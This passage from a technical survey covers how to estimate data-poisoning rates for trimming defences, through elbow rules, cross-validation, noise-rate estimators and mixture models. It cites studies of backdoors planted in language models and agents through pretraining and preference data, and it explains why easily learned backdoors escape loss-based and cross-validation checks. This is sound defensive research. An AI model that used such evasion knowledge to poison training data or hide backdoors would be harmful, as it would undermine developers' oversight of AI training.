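| 0.06 | 0.820 | 0.045 |
| 0.08 | 0.780 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.744 | 0.036 |

The curve is steepest near zero, just as it would be if the first few per cent were poison. As with normally distributed errors, Kneedle would put a false bend at 0.04. iTrim never meets its threshold of 0.001, because the loss falls by at least 0.01 at every step. But this depends on the units. If the mean loss were 0.003, as in most of the experiments by Müller and colleagues, even the first drop would be only 0.00024, and iTrim would stop at once.

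When errors are normally distributed, their squares have a longer tail than an exponential distribution. Trimming the largest 2% of the squared errors lowers their average by 13%, compared with 8% for the exponential.

Real data often contain rare groups that the model predicts badly. Manoj and Blum cite evidence for the "long tail theory" that atypical examples make up a large part of many data sets and a model must memorise them to predict well. Suppose that 4% of the Warfarin records are poison with a loss of 0.5, another 3% belong to patients with an unlisted gene variant and have a loss of 0.2, and all other records have a loss of 0.003. The fixed-model curve then has one bend at 4% and another at 7%. On a grid with steps of 0.02, the printed version of iTrim would choose 0.10 and remove all the patients with the variant, for whom the model most needs data.

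Ordinary mistakes have the same effect. If a clinic enters weekly doses as daily ones in 3% of the records, the bend moves to the combined share of mistakes and poison. Removing these records may well improve the model, but the bend no longer estimates the poisoning rate. In classification, a wrong label usually gives an example a high loss, while an easily learned backdoor gives it a low one. A defender who removes the highest-loss examples first may therefore see a clear bend after removing only the mistakes, with all the poison still in the data set.

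### When trimming finds the wrong records

Even if the poison has far larger errors than the clean data under the right model, TRIM may never find that model. Suppose the clean inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and their answers are all 0, while every poisoned record has input 1 and answer 1. A least-squares line through all the data then predicts 4ε/(1+3ε) at input 1, so a clean record there has an error of 4ε/(1+3ε) and a poisoned record has an error of (1−ε)/(1+3ε).

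At a poisoning rate of 20%, the two errors are equal. Above it, TRIM's first round removes some clean records near input 1 before it removes any poison, even if the defender gives it the true rate. With 24% poison, TRIM still recovers, because the first round removes over half the poison and the second removes almost all the rest. With 25%, the first round removes half the poison, but the second lets some back in. By the fourth round, TRIM keeps all the poison and removes only clean records.

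The trimmed loss can fall even when TRIM removes none of the poison, so a lower loss does not show that trimming has worked. With 25% poison, the loss falls from 0.107 without trimming to 0.044 at the true rate, although all the poison remains. The correct solution would have a loss of zero, but TRIM cannot reach it by improving its current solution.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found a similar threshold in a different synthetic example. They gave TRIM the number of poisoned points, but it began to miss some of them when the poisoning rate exceeded about 24%. They suggest that at high rates the poison pulls the model so far that the errors on clean points are as large as those on poisoned points. The close agreement with the calculation above is a coincidence, since the threshold depends on where the poison lies. Poison at inputs near the middle of the data has less influence on the slope,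 so TRIM could tolerate more of it.

### Rates too small to see

At low poisoning rates, the spacing of the grid limits the estimate. If 1% of the records are poisoned and the candidate rates are 0, 0.02 and so on, the whole effect of the poison disappears in the first step, and the best available estimate is twice the true rate. A finer grid solves this for a regression with a thousand records, but the rates that matter for language models are thousands of times lower.

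In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack.

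The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An iTrim grid with steps of 0.02, or 2%, is too coarse to estimate the second figure, because each step is more than 12,000 times as large. A defender who removed 1% of the largest model's training text would discard at least 6,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one.

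The poison would not show in the average loss either. A model that assigns equal probability to 200,000 tokens has a loss of about 12 per token. If the poisoned tokens had that loss and the clean ones a loss of 2, the attack would raise the average from 2 to 2.000016. Any leftover web page full of garbled characters would have a similar effect.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, a defender needs to know that number as well as the poisoning rate, because the same rate can be harmless in a small data set and dangerous in a large one. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that switched the refusals off. Manoj and Blum had already proved a similar result for simpler classifiers, for which the number of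 poisoned examples an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the pattern may not hold for every kind of attack. It studied models that act as agents and run commands on a user's computer. The models were first trained on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then on clean data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of test prompts, compared with 52% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

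They tested lower rates only with a weaker kind of trigger. In single training runs of the largest model, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The attack still worked at the lowest of these rates, but rarely. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, the number of poisoned documents fell with the rate, so the experiment cannot show which of the two matters.

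In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used poison without a trigger, namely online comments that favour one of two alternatives. The effect grew with the poisoning rate. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured alternative in 3 percentage points more of its answers at a rate of 0.001%, 10 at 0.01% and 19 at 0.1%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the agent experiments, by contrast, larger models kept more of the attack.

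The effect of a given poisoning rate can also change during training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to gibberish and to unexpected language switches depends on both model size and the stage of training. A loss curve from a half-trained model may therefore differ from one computed at the end of training.

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) found that poisoning fewer examples makes a backdoor in an image classifier harder to detect but easier to remove from the trained model. The paper's repair method needs trusted images equal to 1% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, so a defender without clean data cannot use it.

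### Checks a defender can run

A defender can test whether a bend in the training-loss curve is reliable by running TRIM from many random starts at each assumed rate and keeping the lowest trimmed loss. If the loss varies a lot between starts, a bend in a single curve may be an accident of the search.

Agreement between starts is much weaker evidence. In the example with 25% poison, nearly every large random subset contains about 25% poison, so most starts lead to the same wrong answer. Small subsets are more likely to contain no poison, and two points are enough to fit a straight line. But the Warfarin data have 177 input features, and at a poisoning rate of 4%, only about one in 1,400 random subsets of 177 records is free of poison.

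A finer grid can locate a real bend more precisely, but the defender should then compare slopes instead of raw drops in the loss, because the drops shrink with the step size. If all the poison has similar losses, the slope near zero hardly changes as the grid becomes finer. For the exponential losses, it keeps getting steeper, from 4.0 with steps of 0.02 to 6.9 with steps of 0.001. However, poison with widely varying losses can produce the same steepening, and no grid will reveal a bend where poisoned and clean losses overlap.

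The most informative check is for the defender to add poison at a known rate and repeat the whole procedure. If the added records make up a share s of the new data set, the true rate should rise from ε to s + (1−s)ε. For example, if ε is 4% and s is 2%, the new rate is 5.9%. The defender can also count how many of the added records the defence removes, and see whether their losses are high or low. This would show which end of the loss scale to search for a particular trigger.

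This test measures whether the estimate responds correctly to extra poison, not whether it was already right. In the example with a rare gene variant, an elbow rule that stops at the second bend estimates 7% when the true rate is 4%. After the defender adds 2% of similar poison, the estimate becomes 8.9%. The rise is almost exactly right, but the estimate is still about three percentage points too high. Passing the test with added Flip points is also no evidence that the estimate responds correctly to poison designed to resemble clean data. The defender must also keep the share of added records small, because one extra percentage point of poison was enough to make TRIM fail in the earlier example.

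Finally, the defender can compare the removed records with the kept ones by source, date and patient group, which can reveal patterns even when no single record looks wrong. If most of the removed records came from one of the 59 contributors to the Warfarin data, an attack or a systematic recording error would be a likely explanation. If most belonged to patients with the same rare condition, the defence would probably be deleting valid records.

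Checking individual records is useful only if an expert can recognise poison. If an expert examines 50 randomly chosen removed records and correctly judges all of them genuine, the share of poison among the removed records is probably below 6%. The estimate would then be mostly wrong, but the records that the defence kept could still contain poison. If 0.1% of the kept records were poisoned, a random sample of 50 would contain no poison about 95% of the time.

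## Cross-validation when every fold may be poisoned

Cross-validation is the usual way to choose a setting such as ε̂ without a separate validation set. The defender randomly splits the training data into k equal parts, called folds (often k = 5). For each candidate setting, the defender trains a model on all but one fold, measures its loss on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. The defender then chooses the setting with the lowest average held-out loss.

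Müller and colleagues ruled out cross-validation for choosing ε̂ because any split will contain poison. Yet they used cross-validation on the same poisoned data to tune the other settings of their regression models before running either defence. These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because poisoned folds distort some comparisons between models much more than others.

### What a poisoned fold measures

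Write R_clean for a model's expected loss on clean records and R_poison for its expected loss on poisoned ones. Its expected loss on a held-out fold is

(1−ε)R_clean + εR_poison.

Training without trimming minimises the average loss over the contaminated training set. The validation folds come from the same mixture of clean and poisoned data, so with enough data, no other model of the same kind can have a lower validation loss. Ordinary cross-validation therefore favours an estimated poisoning rate of ε̂ = 0, whatever the true rate is.

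Suppose that ε is 0.04 and that the defender compares an untrimmed model with one that TRIM fitted at the correct rate.

| Model | Loss on clean records | Loss on poisoned records | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 0.006 | 0.40 | 0.0218 |
| Trimmed at 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.0229 |

The trimmed model has half the loss on clean records, but cross-validation rejects it because it predicts the poisoned records less well. Its improvement on clean records lowers the average validation loss by 0.96 × 0.003, or 0.0029, while its extra loss on poisoned records raises the average by 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.0040. More folds would not help, because cross-validation scores every record exactly once, so 4% of the validation records are poisoned however the defender splits them.

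Whether cross-validation can identify the more accurate model depends on whether the poison has a pattern that a model can learn. Suppose that, for similar patients, half the poisoned doses are far too high and half are far too low. No model can predict the direction of the error in a held-out record, so every reasonable model has about the same loss on the poison, and differences in total loss come mainly from the clean records. The random errors make the untrimmed model's fit less precise and therefore less accurate, which cross-validation can detect.

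The other settings that Müller and colleagues tuned may be similar. For instance, two curves of different smoothness may predict the poison about equally badly. But ε̂ directly controls how much the model learns from the poison, so poisoned folds are most misleading when used to choose ε̂.

If the poison is a backdoor, validating on poisoned folds favours a model that has learned the trigger. Suppose 1% of the images carry a trigger and the attacker's label, and two classifiers are both right on 95% of clean images. The backdoored classifier also matches the attacker's label on every poisoned image, so its validation accuracy is 95.05%. The other matches none of those labels and scores 94.05%. Cross-validation would therefore select the backdoored classifier, although the two would tie on clean validation data.

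### When noisy validation ranks models correctly

Research on mislabelled data gives a more favourable picture of contaminated validation. The simplest case is symmetric label noise, in which a share ε of the labels is wrong and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. If there are c classes and a classifier's accuracy on correct labels is a, its expected accuracy on the noisy labels is

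(1−ε)a + (1−a)ε/(c−1).

A correct prediction matches the recorded label unless the label is wrong, and a mistaken one matches only if the label is wrong in the same way. The expected score therefore increases linearly with true accuracy a as long as the noise rate ε is below (c−1)/c for c classes, or 90% for ten classes. With 20% noise and ten classes, classifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 72% and 64%, which understates both accuracies but ranks the classifiers correctly.

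The line follows from a more general result by Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They prove that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest accuracy on correct ones, under three conditions. The chance of each wrong label must depend only on the true class. Within each class, the correct label must be more common than any single wrong one. Some available classifier must classify every clean example correctly.

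Their proof also shows how targeted flips can spoil the ranking of imperfect classifiers. Let T(i,j) be the share of class i examples labeled j. Each time a classifier mistakes class i for class j, its expected noisy score falls by T(i,i) − T(i,j). Under symmetric noise, every kind of mistake lowers the score by the same amount, but an attacker can make one kind lower it much less than the rest.

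Suppose a data set contains ten equally common digits, and an attacker relabels 40% of the 7s as 1s, which makes the poisoning rate 4%. Mistaking a 7 for a 1 then lowers the expected accuracy on that example, measured against the poisoned labels, by only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while a mistake on any other digit lowers it by 1. Suppose one classifier calls 40% of the 7s 1s and makes no other mistakes. Its true accuracy is 96%, and its accuracy on the poisoned labels is 95.2%. A second classifier gets every 7 right but misreads 2% of the other digits. Its true accuracy is higher, at 98.2%, but its accuracy on the poisoned labels is only 94.2%, so cross-validation would choose the first classifier, which learned the attack.

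If the attacker relabelled more than half the 7s as 1s, or just over 5% of the data, calling a 7 a 1 would improve the score on the noisy labels. An attacker can also choose which 7s to relabel. If the attacker picks those written with a crossbar, a flexible classifier can learn the rule and match 100% of the noisy labels, whereas a perfectly accurate one matches 96%. Such selective relabelling, like a backdoor, violates the condition that errors depend only on the true class.

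Sampling error also matters. Chen, Ye and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 held-out examples, the measured noisy accuracy exceeds its expected value by at most 4.8 percentage points with 99% probability. The accuracies for neighbouring values of ε̂ may differ by much less, although comparing models on the same examples is more precise than judging each separately.

Noisy validation has often worked well in experiments with ordinary labelling errors. Chen, Ye and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with many real labelling mistakes. The model chosen with 14,000 noisy validation images had an accuracy of 69.1%, compared with 69.0% for the model chosen with 14,000 clean ones.

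Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, using images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. They compared a network's best accuracy during training with its accuracy at the point selected using noisy validation data and at the end of training. To make the label errors realistic, they used a classifier's second guesses as the wrong labels, so that classes that look alike were confused most often. T-Revision, in the table, is a training method that estimates how often each class is mistaken for another.

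| Training method | Label noise | Best accuracy | Chosen by noisy validation | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% symmetric | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary | 50% realistic | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| T-Revision | 50% realistic | 74.1% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary | 90% realistic | 20.8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

At 50% noise, validation on noisy labels was almost as good as perfect knowledge for ordinary training, but more than ten percentage points worse for T-Revision. At 90% noise, it did worse than training to the end.

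*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) reports a case where validation on noisy labels ranked two classifiers in the wrong order. Both the training and the validation labels had 40% noise that depended on the image. One classifier scored 45.9% on the noisy validation labels and 69.9% on the correct ones. The other scored higher on the noisy labels but lower on the correct ones, so a developer with only noisy labels would have chosen it.

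These noise rates are far above most poisoning rates, but the researchers chose the wrong labels at random or to imitate honest mistakes, not to favour a bad model. An attacker can harm validation with only 4% poison by concentrating it, as in the example with the 7s.

### Robust validation losses

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before data poisoning. In *Robust Linear Model Selection by Cross-Validation* (1997), Elvezio Ronchetti, Christopher Field and Wade Blanchard noted that a few outliers can determine which variables cross-validation selects for a regression, so they replaced least squares with estimators that limit the influence of any single record. A defender could adapt this idea to compute ε̂ by making the validation loss less sensitive to extreme records.

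The simplest such loss is the median. In the example with 4% poison, the median held-out loss is 0.006 for the untrimmed model and 0.003 for the trimmed one, so choosing the model with the lower median gives the right answer. But the median ignores how the model treats unusual patients. Suppose 3% of the clean records belong to patients with a rare gene variant. A model trained with these records has a loss of 0.0032 on typical patients and 0.02 on patients with the variant, while a model trained without them has losses of 0.0030 and 0.2. The second model's average clean loss is more than twice as high, at 0.0089 compared with 0.0037, but its median loss is lower. A defender who used the median could therefore trim far too much without noticing.

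As a compromise, the defender can use a trimmed validation loss, which drops a fixed share δ of the held-out records, those with the highest losses, and averages the rest. This δ is separate from ε̂, the share removed in training, and must be the same for every candidate ε̂. The validation loss then avoids the main weakness of the training-loss curve, which tends to fall automatically as ε̂ rises.

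δ does not have to equal the poisoning rate. In the example, the trimmed model wins once the poison left in the validation data is below about 2.9% of the original records, so any δ above 1.1% is enough. But the defender cannot calculate this threshold without knowing the clean and poisoned losses. If δ is much too high, the validation loss ignores the same unusual patients that excessive trimming removes from training. At δ = 0.10, for example, it leaves out the 4% of poison and the worst-predicted 6% of the data, which could include everyone with the gene variant.

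Choosing δ therefore raises the original problem again. A defender who picks the δ with the lowest validation loss will always pick the largest candidate. Testing δ on more of the data doesn't help, since that data is poisoned too. The defender can avoid this problem only by having some outside reason to believe the rate is below a cap, and setting δ to that cap. This requires less information than knowing ε, but it is the same kind of information that confidence intervals require when the rate is unknown.

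It is better to pool the held-out losses from all the folds and trim them together than to trim each fold separately. If 40 of 1,040 records are poisoned, each of five random folds contains eight of them on average, but the standard deviation is about 2.5, so some folds will have 11 or more. Trimming 4% of each fold would leave some of those poisoned records in. Pooling avoids this variation because the whole set contains exactly 40 however it is split.

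Another option is to make each contributor a fold. If one of the 59 contributors to the Warfarin data were the attacker, the other 58 folds would be clean. Whenever one of those was held out, the training set would include the attacker's records, so an untrimmed model would do visibly worse on most of the 58. The defender could then choose the ε̂ with the lowest median loss across folds. This requires reliable records of who supplied what, and it fails if the attacker controls many contributors. A clinic with unusual patients would also have little effect on the median, even if its data were clean.

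None of this works for backdoors. In the example with 1% poison, the classifier without the backdoor is counted wrong on all the poisoned images, in addition to its ordinary mistakes. Trimming 1% of the validation images removes the same number of errors from both classifiers, so the one with the backdoor still has the lower validation error.

### Estimating a noise rate from held-out predictions

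Cross-validation can also estimate the rate directly. The defender trains a network on some of the folds, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and counts how often the predictions disagree with the recorded labels. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) call their version iterative noisy cross-validation (INCV) in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*.

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
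2. Train a network on one half and predict the labels of the other. Then swap the halves and repeat with a new network.
3. In the first round, estimate the noise rate from the share of held-out predictions that agree with the recorded labels.
4. Keep the records on which prediction and label agree, and discard some of those with the highest losses.
5. Repeat with the remaining records, adding the kept ones to the training data each time.

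The estimate relies on an unusual assumption, which is that the network learns the noise as well as the correct labels. If 20% of the training labels are wrong, about 20% of its predictions on new examples should be wrong too, in the same proportions. For symmetric noise, the expected agreement is then

(1−ε)² + ε²/(c−1).

The first term is the chance that the prediction and label are both correct, and the second is the chance that both are the same wrong class. With 20% noise and ten classes, the sum is 0.64 + 0.04/9, or 64.4%. A defender who observes 64.4% agreement can solve for ε and get 20%. Chen, Liao and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and found that a large network trained for 200 passes over the data followed it closely.

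For INCV, however, they used a smaller network and trained it for only 50 passes, partly to save time. Such a network learns less of the noise. If it learned none and predicted every true class correctly, agreement at 20% noise would be 80%, and the formula would give an estimate of only 10.6%. Ordinary mistakes raise the estimate instead. If all the labels are correct but the network is right only 90% of the time, the formula gives an estimate of 5.1%. Expected agreement is 92.2% at a true noise rate of 4%, and also on a clean data set where the network is 92.2% accurate.

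INCV is more convincing as a way to select clean records. With 50% symmetric noise, four rounds kept about 90% of the correctly labelled images, and only about 10% of the kept images had wrong labels.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) estimates a separate noise rate for each pair of classes, so the noise need not be symmetric. Its experiments use four folds.

1. Train on three folds and compute the probability of each class for every record in the fourth. Repeat until all the records have held-out probabilities.
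2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to it over the records with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each record, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one as the record's likely true class. If there are none, leave the record out of the count.
4. Count the records for each combination of recorded label and likely true class, then scale the counts to match the actual number of records with each label.
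5. Add up the counts in which the two classes differ, and divide by the number of records.

Suppose 600 pictures have the label "dog" and 400 have the label "fox". Of the pictures labelled "dog", the method confidently counts 450 as dogs and 50 as foxes. Since 50 is 10% of those 500, it estimates that 10% of all 600 "dog" labels are wrong, which is 60 labels. Of the pictures labelled "fox", it confidently counts 285 as foxes and 15 as dogs, so it estimates that 5% of the 400 "fox" labels are wrong, which is 20 labels. The estimated total is 80 wrong labels out of 1,000, or 8%.

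The thresholds correct for models that are more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt and his co-authors prove that the method finds every label error if the noise depends only on the true class, each label is more common among examples of its own class than among examples of any other, no record reaches the thresholds of two classes, and the model's estimation errors never move a probability across a threshold. The last condition is a form of separation, applied to probabilities instead of losses.

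Confident learning and INCV give different estimates for the attack on the 7s. If the data set has 10,000 digits, 400 of the 1,000 7s carry the label 1. An ideal model of the noisy labels gives every 7 a probability of 0.6 for class 7 and 0.4 for class 1. Confident learning's thresholds for these classes are 0.6 and 0.83, so it counts all 400 relabelled digits as 7s and correctly estimates a rate of 4%. INCV's formula for symmetric noise gives only 2.4%. But the 7s lie exactly on the threshold for their class, and if small errors pushed half of them below it, confident learning's estimate would fall to 2.3%.

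Neither method would detect an easily learned backdoor. With four folds, each model trains on three quarters of the poison, which is usually enough to teach it the trigger. It then predicts the attacker's label for the held-out poison, and the defender counts those records as correct. Both methods also count ordinary labelling mistakes as noise, so in a data set with such mistakes, even a perfect estimate of the noise would exceed the poisoning rate.

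*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) shows how far held-out disagreement can be from a noise rate. Its labels record whether an Android app had disappeared from the store, as a proxy for whether it broke the rules. Many labels may be misleading, because some developers withdraw their apps voluntarily and some harmful apps stay up. In five-fold cross-validation, a logistic regression disagreed with the labels of 264,694 of the 870,514 apps, or 30%.

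INCV's formula for two classes would convert this to a noise rate of 19%. But much of the disagreement probably arises because the task is hard. Even a stronger model could tell removed apps from surviving ones only moderately well. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random removed app above a random surviving one, was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When Dobles Montalvan and colleagues deleted the training apps that the logistic regression had flagged, the AUC fell by 0.023. They concluded that these apps carry useful information.

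That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because the test labels came from the same unreliable source. A model that learned the store's true rules would be penalized for every misleading test label, just as a trimmed regression is penalized on poisoned folds. The researchers also tried an outlier detector that requires the share of outliers to be set in advance. They had no trusted labels for setting that share, so they reported results for five values from 1% to 20%.

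### Preference data

Developers train language models on preference data, in which each record contains two responses to a prompt and a label marking the one an annotator preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. An attacker or a careless annotator can reverse some of the labels.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 accepts the recorded choice, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. The algorithm starts from an ordinary DPO fit, lowers the weight of any comparison that the model contradicts more strongly than a user-set threshold, then refits the model and repeats.

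The method needs no assumed rate, but its settings still have to be chosen. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues chose them using a correctly labeled fifth of the data. They tuned the competing methods the same way, including the assumed rate in methods that correct for a known share of flips and the share of data that trimmed logistic regression removes. With 10% to 40% of the choices reversed at random, the method's average error in the estimated parameters was 38% of their true size, compared with 63% for DPO. These figures apply when the user can tune the method on clean data.

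A contaminated validation set would have been a poor substitute even though these flips were random. Luo and colleagues selected settings by log-loss, which measures whether predicted probabilities are right, and the result for symmetric noise applies only to accuracy. Suppose annotators truly prefer one response 95% of the time, and 20% of the recorded choices are reversed. That response is then the recorded choice 77% of the time, so a model that predicts 77% gets a better log-loss on the noisy data than one that correctly predicts 95%.

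Clean validation data did not protect every method either. When no choices were reversed, trimmed logistic regression had an error of 72%, compared with 16% for DPO. Luo and colleagues attribute such losses to methods that assume a positive flip rate. Validation can select only from the candidate rates it is given, so a defender should always include zero among them.

In one experiment with a language model, researchers chose the method's main setting from three values by validation loss, using a single run with 20% of the preference labels flipped. They then used that setting for every flip rate from 0% to 30%. In 53% to 55% of comparisons, a separate judge model preferred the resulting responses to those from DPO trained on clean labels. One setting therefore worked over a wide range of rates, at least for random flips in this data set. Two of the competing methods were given the true flip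 rate, which a defender would not have.

### Cross-validation compared with elbow rules

The table compares the methods by their assumptions and the computation they require. The number of fits for TRIM is based on six candidate rates and at most 20 fits per run, as in the main test of iTrim.

| Method | Fits of the model | What it assumes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTrim's elbow rule | 146 | Poison has clearly higher losses than clean data | Long tails in clean data create or hide a bend |
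| Ordinary five-fold cross-validation | 650 | No candidate predicts the poison better than another | Favours ε̂ = 0 |
| Trimmed five-fold cross-validation | 650 | Poison has high held-out losses, and its rate is below a known cap | Ignores rare clean records if the cap is too high |
| INCV, four rounds | 8 | Label noise is symmetric, and the network learns it | Counts the network's own mistakes as noise |
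| Confident learning, four folds | 4 | Label noise depends only on the true class | Misses backdoors |

Because the other two noise-rate methods need classes, the alternatives for regression are an elbow rule and trimmed cross-validation. Both depend on TRIM to find the poison. If TRIM converges to a solution that keeps the poison and removes clean records, cross-validation can only compare bad models. Both also fail if poisoned records have ordinary losses, or if a flexible model fits the poison as easily as the clean data.

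Trimmed cross-validation does not need a threshold for what counts as a small change, because its loss can rise again when trimming starts to remove useful clean records. The defender can then look for a minimum instead of a bend. But the minimum may be very shallow. On the Warfarin data, overestimating the rate by a few percentage points seems to do little harm, so the validation losses for those rates would be hard to tell apart. This would make the estimate of ε imprecise but hardly affect the choice of model.

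Ordinary cross-validation correctly favors removing nothing when the data are clean, whereas iTrim's printed rule always removes something. But cross-validation also tends to favor removing nothing when there is systematic poison, so that result is no evidence that the data set is clean.

None of the papers discussed here compares cross-validation with an elbow rule on the same poisoned data. The work on noisy labels compares training methods and ways of finding wrong labels, not rules for choosing ε̂. The 156 poisoned training sets from the iTrim experiments would suit this comparison.

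## Estimating the rate from scores or from a model of the clean data

Elbow rules and cross-validation compare models fitted at many assumed rates. A defender can instead score every record, for example by its loss, and estimate the poisoning rate from the distribution of the scores. This requires neither an elbow in a curve nor held-out data. But the contaminated data alone do not determine the rate, so the defender has to assume something about the shape of the clean score distribution, the poisoned one, or both.

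### Mixtures fitted to the losses

An early version of this idea came from research on mislabelled images. A neural network usually learns the correctly labelled images before it memorises the wrong labels, so for part of training the losses form two groups, low for correctly labelled images and high for mislabelled ones. In 2019, Eric Arazo and co-authors modelled these groups as a mixture of two beta distributions, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1.

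1. For each image, use the current curves to compute the probability that it belongs to the high-loss group.
2. Refit both curves and the size of each group, counting each image according to these probabilities.

The final size of the high-loss group is an estimate of the noise rate. Arazo and co-authors mainly used the probabilities for individual images to decide how much to trust each label during training.

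DivideMix (Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi, 2020) uses two normal distributions instead. It keeps the images in the high-loss group but ignores their labels. Li, Socher and Hoi found that the beta mixture failed when the wrong labels followed a pattern, for example when many cats were labelled "dog". A network learns such a pattern early and becomes confident about it, so nearly all the losses are close to zero and the two groups overlap. DivideMix therefore penalises overconfident predictions at the start of training, which keeps the groups further apart. Attackers tend to use patterns too, and an easily learned backdoor can put the poison in the low-loss group.

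Overlap between clean and poisoned scores makes the estimate imprecise even if the defender knows both distributions exactly. Suppose the clean scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the poisoned scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 1. With 1,000 records and a true rate near zero, no unbiased estimate can have a standard error below 2.4 percentage points, so a rate of 4% would be hard to tell from zero.

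In practice the defender has to guess the shapes, and a wrong guess can give a poisoning rate above zero when every record is clean. Suppose all the records are clean and their losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. A normal curve is symmetric, so a mixture of two normal curves needs its second component to cover the long tail. If the two curves have equal width and the mixture matches the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the losses, the second component is centred at 4.5 and contains 4.6% of the data, which the defender would wrongly conclude is poisoned.

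But if the assumed shapes are right, a mixture can recover more of the true rate than a model of the clean data alone. In the earlier example with 10% poison and two overlapping bell curves, the closest single normal distribution implied a rate of only 5.5%. With enough data, a mixture of two normal distributions would give the full 10%, because it also assumes that the poison is normally distributed. However, the attacker chooses the poison's distribution and has no reason to make it normal.

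### Scores from several anomaly detectors

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, relax both assumptions by allowing many groups of any size and using scores from ten anomaly detectors instead of one loss. Without using labels, an anomaly detector scores how unusual a record looks. For example, one detector measures the distance to a record's nearest neighbours, and another measures how easy the record is to isolate from the rest. The method returns a probability distribution for the rate rather than a single number.

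1. Run all the detectors, take logarithms of their scores to shorten the long tails, and put the scores on a common scale. Each record now has ten coordinates, and higher values mean more unusual.
2. Fit a mixture of normal distributions in this ten-dimensional space. A Bayesian prior lets the data determine the number of components and favours a few large ones alongside many small ones.
3. Rank the components from most to least anomalous. A component ranks high if its average scores are high and vary little.
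4. Estimate the probability that the top component consists of anomalies, then the probability that the second does if the first does, and so on down the list.
5. Combine these probabilities with the sizes of the components.

For example, suppose the components contain 2%, 3% and 95% of the data. If the first is anomalous with probability 0.99 and, when it is, the second is also anomalous with probability 0.5, then the rate is 2% or 5%, each with probability just under 0.5, and the average is about 3.5%. The third component cannot count as anomalous, because the method rules out rates above 25%. The full method also allows for uncertainty about the sizes of the components, which spreads out each of these values.

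The probabilities in step 4 come from an S-shaped curve. Its two parameters depend on the user's estimates of the probability that the data contain no anomalies and the probability that more than 15% of the data are anomalies. Perini and colleagues set both probabilities to 1% by default.

Unlike an ordinary prior, these answers cannot be overturned by the data, because the program chooses the curve for each data set so that the final distribution agrees with both of them. With the default settings, a data set therefore gets about a 1% probability of having more than 15% poison, whether it actually has 2% or 20%. A clean data set gets a 99% probability of containing anomalies. The method can estimate a moderate rate if the defender already believes the rate is moderate, but it cannot detect whether an attack has taken place.

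Perini and colleagues tested the method on 20 standard benchmarks and two sets of wind-turbine measurements in which the anomalies were icing on the blades. They used the average of each distribution as the estimate and compared it with 21 simpler rules for setting a cutoff on the scores. The method's average absolute error was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 and 3.6 for the two best rules. The method had the smallest error on eight of the 22 data sets.

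The distributions were also fairly well calibrated, so an interval with a stated probability of, say, 80% contained the true rate on about 80% of the data sets. The observed frequency was within five percentage points of the stated one in over 76% of cases and never more than ten points away. Calibration got worse with fewer detectors but was still fairly good with five. Changing the user's two answers to values between 0.01% and 10% had little effect on the average error. The paper reports this error as 0.252 to 0.32, but the decimal point must be one place too far to the right, since the default setting gives 0.026.

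Perini and colleagues measured the effect on detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged records that are real anomalies with the share of anomalies flagged. For each data set they used the detectors that did best when given the true rate. The F1 score was on average about 12% lower with their estimated rate than with the true one. With the best of the simpler rules it was 13% lower, and with the next best 28% lower. In a quarter of cases the score was higher with the estimated rate than with the true rate, because the detectors ranked some records wrongly and a slightly different cutoff happened to offset these errors.

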